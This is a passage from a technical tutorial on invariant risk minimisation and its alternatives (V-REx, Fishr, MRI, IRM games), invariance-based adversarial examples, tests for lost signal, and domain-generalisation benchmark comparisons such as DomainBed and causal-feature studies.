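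A network that memorises its training examples also makes the penalty vanish, but its training accuracy is then near 100%. On the coloured digits, colour and digit together allow only about 85% accuracy in training, so anything much higher means the network has memorised noisy labels. Switching to a penalty on differences in risk doesn't help, because the risks are then all zero too. A smaller network, stronger weight decay or earlier stopping can leave enough training loss for a penalty to act on.

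Finite samples cause trouble because the true signal never looks perfectly invariant in them. For the digit-only predictor in the original two-bit model, with 25,000 images per environment, the derivative has a standard error of about 0.0027. An error of that size, squared and multiplied by a λ of 100,000, adds 0.75 to the objective in each environment. The constant predictor 0 incurs no such penalty, and its ordinary loss is only 0.125 higher. A network can offset some of the sampling error by adjusting its weights, for instance by using a little colour, but it has less room to do so with more environments. In Kamath and colleagues' example with slightly perturbed environments, IRMv1 behaved almost normally at small λ, then switched abruptly to the constant 0 as λ increased. They suggest that λ should grow with the sample size, but nobody has yet worked out the rate.

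The result also depends on where training starts. Huh and Baidya ran IRMv1 from several starting points on a regression problem with one signal and one nuisance. The constraint had four separate solutions, two of which used the nuisance, and most runs did not reach the right one. This dependence usually shows up as a wide spread in results between random seeds. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* got reasonable results only by starting with no penalty and raising it slowly, rather than suddenly as in the original experiment, and even then training was unstable for some seeds.

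Part of the difficulty comes from using a pure penalty. If c_e is the derivative in environment e, the penalty's pull weakens as c_e approaches zero, so only a huge weight brings c_e close to zero, and huge weights make training unstable. Huh and Baidya instead use the augmented Lagrangian method, which minimises

R + μ Σ_e c_e² + Σ_e m_e c_e.

R is the average risk. Each multiplier m_e starts at zero and accumulates c_e during training, so it keeps changing until the constraint holds. A moderate μ of about 10 is therefore enough. On the coloured digits, this method raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 23% to 66%.

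The better optimiser then ran into the flaw in the relaxation. In a version with a more reliable digit, IRMv1 reached 91% accuracy at test, but its loss rose from 0.17 in training to 0.47. A network trained on data in which colour carried no information had losses of 0.22 and 0.24. (Huh and Baidya state a digit error of 10% for this task, but that network's 94% accuracy suggests a rate nearer 5%, which is in the range where the relaxation fails with cross-entropy.)

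### Comparing something other than the gradient

Several replacements for IRMv1 compare a different statistic across environments. The next table applies three of them to Kamath and colleagues' example.

| Statistic compared | Relaxed solution, β = 0.2 | Relaxed solution, β = 0.25 | Digit only, both environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative at w = 1 (IRMv1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk (V-REx) | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.180 |
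| Variance of the derivative across examples (Fishr) | 0.091 | 0.109 | 0.230 |
| Mean of f(X)Y (MRI-v1) | 0.698 | 0.665 | 0.640 |

The last three statistics each differ between environments for the relaxed solution but not for the digit-only predictor, so checking any one of them would have revealed the failure.

**Variance of risks.** V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), minimises

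Σ_e R_e + λ Var(R₁, …, R_m).

"Extrapolation" is easiest to understand in the original two-bit model, where the risk of any fixed predictor is linear in β. Extending the line through pooled ERM's two training risks, 0.167 and 0.269, to β = 0.9 gives its test loss of 0.985. Making the training risks equal flattens the line, so the risk can't grow as the shift gets larger. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) adds that how well this works depends on the diversity of the training environments.

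V-REx also responds to covariate shift, which IRM's constraint ignores. The V-REx paper tested this on coloured digits whose mix of classes, shapes or shades also differed between environments, with 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At the stronger levels, IRM never did better than chance. V-REx did better than chance in 4.4% of trials with class imbalance, 23.7% with shape imbalance and 2.0% with shade imbalance, so it was more robust, but most settings still failed.

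**Gradient variance.** Fishr looks at the gradient of the loss for each example separately. For environment e, let v_e be the variance of these gradients, computed for each network weight, and let v be the average of v_e over environments. The penalty is

(1/m) Σ_e ‖v_e − v‖².

IRMv1 averages the derivative within an environment, so positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they do in the relaxed solution, but their variance can't cancel this way. The table uses only the gradient for the multiplier w. *Fishr* shows that matching these variances across environments also makes the risks and the curvature of the loss more similar. On large networks, the method uses only the final layer's gradients, and it added 2.7% to training time in one test.

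**Label-conditioned outputs.** Huh and Baidya's criterion, MRI, requires the mean output given the label to be the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires this of the mean label given the output. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that the mean of f(X)Y be the same in every environment. For a predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ in the two-bit model, this mean is 0.8w₁ + w₂b, which is constant across environments exactly when w₂ = 0. The condition is linear, so it doesn't split the solutions into separate points as IRMv1's does, and with a convex loss, training reaches the same solution from every starting point. For linear models, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes every nuisance dimension if there are more environments than nuisance dimensions and the environments are varied enough.

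All three replacements can penalize the true cause where IRMv1 does not. In Example 1 from Arjovsky and colleagues, the variance of both the cause X₁ and the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. For the predictor X₁, IRMv1's derivative is zero in both environments, but the squared error is 10 and 20, the variance of the derivative is 100 and 400, and the mean of f(X)Y is 10 and 20.

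With a strong penalty, V-REx selects the worst predictor here, X₂, which is an effect of the target. X₂ is the only linear predictor with equal risks, since its error variance is 1 in both environments. The V-REx paper acknowledges that the method does poorly when noise in the target varies between environments. Huh and Baidya likewise state that MRI needs the distributions of the label and the signal to stay constant, whereas exact IRM does not.

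An analyst can often tell which case applies. If some hospitals record a diagnosis more carelessly than others, or some annotators are less consistent, equal risks are the wrong target. *RMBRec* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a shopping recommender that treats views, additions to the basket and purchases as environments and penalises the variance of the loss across them. They chose this penalty over IRMv1 because earlier work found it more stable and efficient to optimise. But they also describe views as much noisier than purchases, so a model that captured real preferences perfectly would probably still have unequal losses.

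In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) slightly modify the V-REx penalty and use theory to derive a scheme for tuning its weight, so the user has less to guess.

### Adding to IRM or changing how it is trained

Other proposals keep IRM's constraint and add a second condition. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues found that IRM degrades badly when the environment strongly affects both the nuisance and the label. Suppose every photograph from one country is green and 90% show cows, while every photograph from another is brown and 10% show cows. A predictor that outputs a cow probability of 0.9 for green and 0.1 for brown is optimal in both countries. Because the countries share no colour, IRM cannot check whether the same colour predicts cows equally often in both. Guo and colleagues add class-conditional matching,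 which would reject colour in this example because photographs of cows are green in one country and brown in the other.

An information bottleneck addresses the case where the signal already determines the label. IRM's constraint can't exclude added nuisance there, so Ahuja and co-authors (2021) prefer the representation with the lowest entropy, and in practice use its variance as a stand-in:

Σ_e [R_e + λ × (IRMv1 penalty in e)] + γ Var(Φ(X)).

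Mixing in a nuisance usually makes Φ(X) take more distinct values, so the term favours a Φ that uses only the signal. If the nuisance is an exact copy of the signal in training, adding it creates no extra values, and the term can't favour the signal over the nuisance.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) avoids the penalty by giving each environment its own final layer w_e. The predictor uses their average. Training updates the layers in turn, choosing each w_e to minimise the risk in its own environment while the others stay fixed. If no environment's risk can be reduced by changing its own layer, the average is optimal in all of them, which is IRM's constraint.

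The procedure can fail to settle if no shared optimum exists. When the representation is colour alone in the original two-bit model, the optimal average weight is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. Starting from zero, the first environment sets its weight to 1.6, the second sets its own to −0.4, the first moves to 2.0, and the weights keep moving apart without end. Capping each weight's magnitude at 5 stops the weights at 5 and −3.8, but their average is then 0.6, so the predictor still uses colour.

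PAIR, from *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), treats the ordinary risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty as three separate objectives. It adjusts their weights during training, rather than fixing them in advance, and looks for a solution where no objective can improve without another getting worse. The user specifies how to balance the objectives. Including the V-REx penalty rules out the relaxed solution in Kamath and colleagues' example but brings back the difficulty with unequal noise.

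The remaining approach changes the features the network starts with when the penalty is applied. ERM tends to learn colour first and may neglect the digit, so a penalty that removes colour leaves the network with few useful features. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* therefore trains a series of models, each of which must do well on examples that the earlier features handled badly. It then trains one network to reproduce all their predictions, and only afterwards applies the invariance penalty. This helps the optimiser find a good solution, but it can't fix an objective whose best solution uses the nuisance.

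### A training procedure

1. **Divide the environments first.** Reserve one for validation and one for the final test, which leaves at least two for training. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* therefore counts four as the minimum. With fewer, the validation role can rotate among the training environments if at least two remain for each run.
2. **Choose the penalty from what may vary.** If the noise in the target differs between environments, use IRMv1 and check its solution for the failure described above. If the noise is constant, V-REx or Fishr is safer.
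3. **Begin with ERM.** Set the penalty to zero or nearly zero until the network has learned useful features, and treat the length of this phase as a setting to tune. In the coloured-digit searches that Kamath and colleagues describe, it lasted between 50 and 250 of 501 steps.
4. **Raise the penalty gradually or in one jump.** The same searches drew λ on a logarithmic scale between 100 and 1,000,000. Each new method or dataset needs its own search. When λ is large, divide the whole objective by it, so that the steps don't suddenly become enormous.
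5. **Record the loss, accuracy, penalty and spread of outputs for each environment.** A spread near zero means collapse, and near-perfect training accuracy with no penalty means memorisation. Equal accuracies with unequal losses suggest that the network still uses the nuisance, unless the noise differs.
6. **Select on the validation environment.** Use the loss as well as the accuracy, give ERM the same number of trials, and repeat the chosen setting with several seeds.
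7. **Use the test environment once.**

A validation environment is useful only if the nuisance predicts the label less accurately there than the causal signal does. In the original two-bit model, ERM follows colour and has an error rate of β, while the digit-only predictor has an error rate of 25%. A validation environment with β = 0.15 would therefore favour ERM, and one with β = 0.35 would favour the digit-only predictor. Whoever chooses the environment needs some idea of which shifts to expect.

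### Why test data can't choose the model

A test environment is supposed to show how well a method handles an unseen shift. If researchers use the test labels to choose the penalty weight, stopping time or seed, the result shows only that some setting works there, and a user facing a new environment would have no way to find that setting.

Picking the best of many runs also inflates the score by chance. IRM's test accuracy on the coloured digits had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With that spread, the best of 50 runs with the same expected accuracy will on average score more than five points above it.

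It is also unfair to ERM, which could have trained on the same labels. If we add the test environment to the pool in equal amounts, colour disagrees with the label (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9)/3 = 40% of the time. The digit then predicts the label better than colour does, and pooled ERM outputs 0.64 or 0.33 for a digit of +1, depending on colour. The sign of its output always matches the digit, so it reaches 75% accuracy in every environment without a penalty.

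On one benchmark's version of the coloured digits, IRM's advantage over ERM depends almost entirely on which data is used to choose the settings. With settings chosen on data from the test environment, *Fishr* reports 67.7% accuracy for IRM, 67.0% for V-REx and 57.8% for ERM. With settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, the V-REx paper reports 51.8%, 52.1% and 52.0%. These figures average over several choices of test environment, some of them easy. The V-REx paper also tested V-REx on the original task with settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen using test data. V-REx reached 68.7%, a figure the paper prints struck through.

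## Testing for lost signal as well as for reliance on nuisance

An invariance penalty rewards a network for ignoring nuisance. If the test afterwards also looks only at nuisance, it favours whichever network ignores the most. A fair test therefore measures both requirements for a good predictor. For an input with signal s and nuisance n, the measurements are

nuisance response = E|f(s, n′) − f(s, n)|,
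signal response = E|f(s′, n) − f(s, n)|,

where s′ calls for a different answer from s. In the original two-bit model, starting with both bits at +1, they come to:

| Predictor | Change when colour flips | Change when digit flips | Class follows colour | Class follows digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 1.20 | 0.58 | yes | no |
| Digit only, 0.5 × X₁ | 0 | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
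| Shrunken colour, 0.01 × X₂ | 0.02 | 0 | yes | no |

An invariance test alone can't distinguish the constant predictor from the digit-only predictor, because both pass. The predictor in the last row, which resembles a network whose outputs have collapsed during training, would probably pass too. Its output barely changes, but its predicted class changes every time the colour does, so it helps to record changes in class as well as in output.

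A larger response to the signal isn't always better. The predictor X₁ moves by 2 when the digit flips, but it should move by only 1 because the digit is wrong a quarter of the time.

The two measurements also reveal the failure that Kamath and colleagues found in the version with a more reliable digit. There, the scalar relaxation of IRM does worse than ERM on both measurements, because its output changes more when colour flips (0.66, compared with 0.49 for ERM) and less when the digit flips (1.25, compared with 1.38).

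### Changing an image while the output stays fixed

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) used an invertible network to find out how much an image can change before a trained network's prediction changes. An invertible network turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and can run backwards to recover the image. Only the first numbers on the list, the logits (one per class), determine the predicted probabilities.

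They combined the logits from one image with the remaining outputs from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network was a reasonable classifier, with a top-choice error of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for the older VGG19. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary network, ResNet-152.

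These pictures are artificial, and their logits and leftovers might never occur together in a photograph. So the experiment doesn't measure how often a network fails to detect a real change of class.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss. Let z_s be the logits, z_n the leftover numbers and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Since an invertible network loses nothing,

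I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

Cross-entropy training increases only the first term on the right. Once the logits predict the training labels, the leftovers add no further information about those labels, even if they could predict the labels on their own. In the network trained on handwritten digits, a separate classifier that used only the leftovers was more accurate than the logits.

The argument applies to any loss computed only from outputs and labels, so I doubt that changing to square loss would help.

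To test the idea, they added to each training digit a single pixel whose position revealed the class, and removed it at test time. An ordinary network made no training errors but misclassified 73.8% of the test images. The digits were still legible, but the pixel had made their shapes unnecessary for classifying the training images. An invertible network had an error of 57.1%. Adding a second classifier to predict the label from the outputs not used for classification, and training the network to make that prediction fail, reduced the error to 34.7%, which is still high for clear digits.

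### Robustness to a ball of the wrong size

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail, offers the clearest evidence that training for invariance can destroy signal. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds. Both start from a correctly classified input x and change it to x* by at most a distance ε:

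- **Sensitivity-based:** f(x*) ≠ f(x), although the true class is the same.
- **Invariance-based:** f(x*) = f(x), although the true class has changed.

Without the limit on distance, one mistake can count as both reliance on nuisance and lost signal, as Jacobsen and colleagues observed. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a cow on grass and a camel on sand, but calls a cow on sand a camel. Its label changes when only the scenery differs between two images of cows, and stays the same when only the animal differs between two images on sand.

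The usual defence trains a model to give the same answer for every input within distance ε of a training example x, a region called a norm ball. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would move x into another class. If ε is greater than ε*, the model has to give the same answer to an image of a different class. Keeping ε at or below ε* avoids this, but the model may still fail on changes larger than ε* that preserve the class. Such changes exist because pixel distance matches human perception badly.

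A better distance measure would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the original classification task. If images of the same class were always closer together than images of different classes, copying the label of the nearest example would classify every image correctly.

Their theoretical model shows how a defence against attacks can lead a classifier to rely on the nuisance. A feature x₁, equal to ±0.5, defines the class. Another feature, x₂, equals ±1 and is almost unrelated to the class in the wider world, but in a tidied dataset it might match the class 95% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. A classifier that must withstand this attacker therefore does well on the dataset by using x₂ and ignoring x₁.

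They altered 100 handwritten digits from MNIST under each of several limits. The automated method found the closest image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The last two columns of the table cover only images that people relabelled. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

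| Alteration | Succeeded with people | Undefended network agreed with people | Robust networks agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount (about 26 on average) | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0–19% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

Some of these percentages are based on only a few dozen images, but every robust network did worse than the undefended one under every limit. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with different values of ε, and agreement with people fell as ε grew.

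One network was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images, no matter how an attacker changed the pixels by up to 0.4. On the 100 automated alterations of that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time, and its label matched the one people gave 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as right even when the altered image shows a different digit.

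### Replies and later evidence

*Fundamental Tradeoffs* leaves open whether better training could avoid the trade-off. Training with small rotations and shifts helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of example when a network trains on both at once rather than one after the other. It also finds that the earlier method for generating invariance-based examples assigns some wrong labels, and uses human labels instead. The agreement figures above also came from human labels, so this problem doesn't affect them.

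MNIST is an easy case, because networks can withstand large perturbations there. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. Attacks fooled the best network in the study on 2,629 of 10,000 images. After three people and GPT-4 had labelled these images, the researchers judged that 727 no longer showed the original class. On 39% of the 727, the network responded to a real change in the image and gave the same answer as most of the people, but that answer was scored as an error.

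Excluding the images that no longer showed their original class raised the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the full set at about 90%, assuming that people would correctly classify every image the network did. The three people were all members of the research team, so a larger independent panel might well give a different figure.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how varied the images are that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise and adjusted images until a network assigned them to a class with more than 90% probability. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images they reached for one class varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of a class vary in about 10 to 20. Across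 18 networks, those with fewer such dimensions were more robust, but even the most robust had far too many. Most of these images look like noise to people, so they show that networks are confident when they shouldn't be, more than that networks confuse one animal with another. Still, the results suggest that a network can be too sensitive in some directions and too invariant in others.

Invariance can also spread to transformations that the training did not target. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that training a network to ignore rotation and shear also made it less responsive to mirror flips. That would be harmless for recognizing cows, but it would make the letters b and d harder to tell apart.

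### A test with provable answers

In most two-sided tests, someone has to judge whether an edit changes the right answer. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, avoid this by using a task where a proof can settle it. The input is a network of points joined by links, each with a cost. The model must say which links belong to the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set that connects all the points. Dong and Qin make three kinds of edit:

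- Attach new points through one link. No loop can pass through that link, so the answer for every original link stays the same.
- Attach new points through two links. This creates a loop through old and new points, and they keep only cases where an original link drops out of the tree. They prove that exactly one does.
- Attach nothing, but make an unused link cheap enough to enter the tree. Exactly two answers change.

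They trained a graph transformer with several invariance objectives, all using only the one-link edit. The table gives averages over three runs for inputs with 16 original points.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Invariance training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed wrongly after a one-link attachment | 2.91% | 0.52–2.02% |
| Responded to a two-link attachment | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Responded to a cheaper link | 99.5% | 99.5–99.6% |

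Accuracy on unedited inputs hardly changed, and someone who tested for lost signal only by making links cheaper would have concluded that the training had lost none. But the model had become less responsive to attached material in general, which is an easy way to satisfy an objective when no training example contains an attachment that matters. Training on correctly labelled one-link attachments alone, without an explicit penalty, also lowered the response to 76.9%.

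This trade-off isn't inherent to the task. Dong and Qin ran the ordinarily trained model separately on each part of the input that shares no loop with the rest. The wrongly changed answers disappeared, and the response to two-link attachments was 98.1%. Few tasks can be split this cleanly, so for others they suggest also training on edits that change the answer, which they didn't try.

The two answer-changing edits differ in other ways besides whether they attach points. For example, the two new links have unusually low weights. We therefore can't tell from the experiment which difference hid the loss, and its inputs were all synthetic. Even so, I think the practical advice is sound that a model trained to ignore one kind of edit should be tested on edits of that kind that do change the answer.

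### What an environment penalty can discard

Methods such as IRM have a similar problem, although they don't use norm balls. They penalise instability across environments, so they can also penalise useful signal that isn't stable.

A predictor can lose a weak signal with little change in accuracy or loss. Suppose we add a third bit, X₃, to the two-bit model. It disagrees with the label 44% of the time in one training environment and 46% in the other, independently of the other errors. Among predictors that ignore colour, the best on pooled data is 0.496X₁ + 0.075X₃. With λ at 100,000, IRMv1 reduces the weight on X₃ to about 0.004, even with unlimited data. Accuracy stays at 75% because the digit still determines the predicted class. The loss rises by less than 0.003. Flipping X₃ directly would reveal the change, since the flip moves the output by 0.15 without the penalty and by 0.007 with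 it.

Redundant signal can also be lost, for a different reason. If an animal's head and body each identify it in every training photograph, a representation that keeps only the head satisfies the constraint and loses no accuracy, but it fails when a tree hides the head. The example of the digits with the telltale pixel shows how severe such a failure can be, although that network kept the nuisance and dropped the signal.

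Strong signal can be lost if its reliability varies between environments. Suppose haze makes the digit bit wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other, while colour is wrong 10% and 20% of the time as before. Then only the constant predictor 0 satisfies IRM's exact constraint. Enforcing invariance would therefore discard a useful signal, since the digit would still be right at least 70% of the time in both environments.

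Marginal matching has a similar problem. Arjovsky and colleagues note that it fails in their Example 1 because the distribution of the true cause, X₁, differs between environments.

### Paired examples, calibration and probes

Pairs of edited examples most directly measure a model's responses to nuisance and to causal signal. Dong and Qin cite Niu and Bansal (2018), who paired edits that should change a dialogue model's output with edits that shouldn't, and called a failure to respond to the first kind "over-stability". A hundred answer-changing pairs are enough to distinguish a response rate of 98% from one of 75%. Like edited training data, though, the pairs can omit a nuisance or introduce new cues.

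Whether a test detects lost signal can also depend on the class it starts from. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two classes of points in 500 dimensions, each on its own sphere, one inside the other. The classifier estimates a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. Changing only those coordinates can move an inner point to the outer sphere without changing the prediction. This test fails for points that start on the outer sphere. Moving an outer point around its sphere, so that more of its length lies in the ignored coordinates, does expose the problem, because the classifier then labels it an inner point. This second test doesn't expose the problem for points that start on the inner sphere.

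Attack images made for one model may also be a poor test of another. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes attacks that change an image without changing the model's correct prediction. It cites earlier work in which such attacks transferred between architectures much less well than ordinary attacks.

Calibration by environment can be tested without editing inputs. Among examples with the same output, the average label should be the same in every environment. When pooled ERM outputs 0.889 in the original two-bit model, the average label is 0.929 in one training environment and 0.846 in the other. With 1,000 images from each environment, that gap is about 2.3 standard errors. A predictor that always outputs 0 passes, because the average label is 0 in both environments. A predictor that relies on a nuisance also passes if the nuisance has the same relation to the label in every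 environment. The test should therefore be paired with a measure of how much the predictor responds to the signal.

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a chosen feature from the representation Φ. If a probe can't recover the digit, the network has probably lost it, unless the probe is too simple to read it. Recovering the digit is weaker evidence, because the final layer may not use it. In the invertible network, for example, the leftover numbers contained the class, but the predictions did not depend on them.

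Probes for nuisance can also suggest that a representation encodes the nuisance when it doesn't. In the pooled two-bit data, a probe can guess the colour correctly 67.5% of the time from a representation that contains only the digit, because both bits are correlated with the label. Among images with the same label, the digit carries no information about colour, so the probe should do no better than always guessing the more common colour. If Φ does keep the colour, only changing the colour and observing the output can show whether the prediction depends on it.

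## Comparing invariant training with ordinary training on new environments

IRM beats ERM on the coloured digits, but there the experimenters built the shift by hand and used test labels to choose the settings. In practice, a model trained on photographs from ten camera sites or records from five hospitals may need to work in an environment not used for training or tuning. Large comparisons have found no clear advantage from invariance penalties in such environments. Researchers disagree about whether the problem lies with the methods or the benchmarks.

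### A strong baseline

A fair comparison requires holding out at least one whole environment, giving every method the same number of tuning trials, and deciding in advance how to choose among those trials. Researchers also need to build the empirical risk minimization (ERM) baseline as carefully as the competing methods, but they often neglect this.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how ERM's accuracy on five collections of natural pictures changed with the size of the network and with random cropping, flipping and recolouring of the pictures. Average accuracy in held-out environments was 57.4% for the smaller network with unaltered pictures and 63.3% for the larger one with altered pictures. (Their printed averages, 62.4% and 66.6%, also include two sets of digits that these choices did not affect.) This 5.9-point gain is about three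 times the largest average gain over ERM by any of 13 competing methods on the same pictures. A researcher who gives a new method the larger network but copies ERM's score from an older paper could easily credit the method with the network's improvement.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used their DomainBed software to compare ERM with IRM, V-REx, domain-adversarial training and ten other methods on seven image datasets. Both had co-authored the original IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance. For each method and test environment, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training about 58,000 networks in all. For natural images, every method started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

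The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the possible test environments, with standard errors. For these results, settings were chosen by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often colour matches the label | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.7 ± 0.1 |
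| VLCS | Photo collection | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.5 ± 0.5 |
| PACS | Photo, painting, cartoon or sketch | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.8 |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 64.3 ± 2.2 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera-trap site | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 0.8 |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.9 ± 2.8 |
| Average | | 66.6 | 65.4 |

Most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet. Without it, the averages are 70.9% for ERM and 70.6% for IRM.

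Terra Incognita uses the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues, which are field data where the site is a known nuisance variable. IRM leads ERM on it by 1.5 points, but this is within the sampling error and depends on how the settings were chosen. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead left out one training environment at a time and chose the settings that did best on the omitted one, ERM scored 41.4% and IRM 41.2%. ERM led by 53.0% to 50.5% when they chose settings using images from the test site.

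The rule also affects the averages over all seven datasets:

| Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
| Images from the test environment | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 |

CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the representation across environments, had the highest average under all three rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule, but CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points in the second row. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM and recommend either ERM or CORAL.

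In the last row, even with settings chosen with the help of test labels, IRM beat ERM only on Colored MNIST and scored lower on the other six datasets.

Ties with ERM are partly due to careful tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of these methods behave like ERM at some settings, such as a penalty weight of zero. If a weak penalty performs best on held-out training images, tuning will select it. A tie therefore doesn't show that a strong penalty would have failed in the test environment, though a user who tuned the same way would not have found that penalty either.

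They also doubt that some of the tasks are realistic. Someone who wanted to classify cartoons would do better to label a few cartoons than to train only on photographs. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as more useful tests.

### Pretraining and unseen environments

The quality of the pretrained network may matter more than the training method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hypothesise that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy is the main influence on accuracy in new environments. If so, finding a better pretrained network would be a better first step than adding an invariance penalty.

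Pretraining also makes it harder to tell which environments are new. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed's protocol for not explicitly addressing pretrained weights, even though the task by definition requires an unseen test environment. If a network has already learned from millions of sketches on the web, holding out the sketches in PACS does not make them unfamiliar. A high score on them would be real and useful, but it would be weak evidence of how the network handles a nuisance that its pretraining did not cover.

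More data does not necessarily remove a spurious correlation. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the researcher Olawale Salaudeen says people tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use. He thinks some critical applications need more protection against spurious correlations. But broad pretraining may include examples where the correlation is absent or reversed, which can help ERM a great deal.

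### Causal features and all features

If the relation between a target and its causes is stable, a model that uses only the causes might transfer better than one that uses every feature. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables whose columns have known meanings, and each task had data from more than one environment.

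They sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner:

- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the target or that both affect it and are affected by it.
- **Anti-causal:** the target almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue for.

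For a diagnosis of diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure was anti-causal. The strict definition left few features in many tasks:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
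| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt tuned a range of methods with 50 trials each and chose settings by validation accuracy in the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models using all features were the most accurate in both the training environments and new ones, up to sampling error. Models using the arguably causal features came second, and models using the causal features came last.

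Using only causal features also did not generally reduce the loss of accuracy in new environments. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with the causal ones. It fell less with the causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Like the constant predictor in the two-bit model, that model is stable because it ignores its inputs, so its predictions give no information about individual patients.

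In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments. One would expect this if a disease produces its symptoms in much the same way everywhere. Using only causal features would exclude such symptoms, even though they satisfy class-conditional invariance.

Eight tasks had enough training environments for invariant training methods such as IRM and V-REx, and none of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt report ICP results for six tasks, and ICP classified any features as causes in only one of them. Other causal discovery methods also returned few features, and one classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

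### Objections to the tabular comparison

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that the causal labels are uncertain. They checked whether labeling mistakes could explain the result by removing causal features one at a time, adding single features to the arguably causal set, and trying 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set of features. The exception was in a task on predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in new environments. Since the skill clearly affects the answer, this exception doesn't support the case for causal features.

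These checks make a single wrong label an unlikely explanation. They are less informative about combinations of wrong labels, because there are so many to test. The diabetes task, for example, has 25 features, which form more than 33 million subsets. Relabelling also cannot add a cause that is missing from the data.

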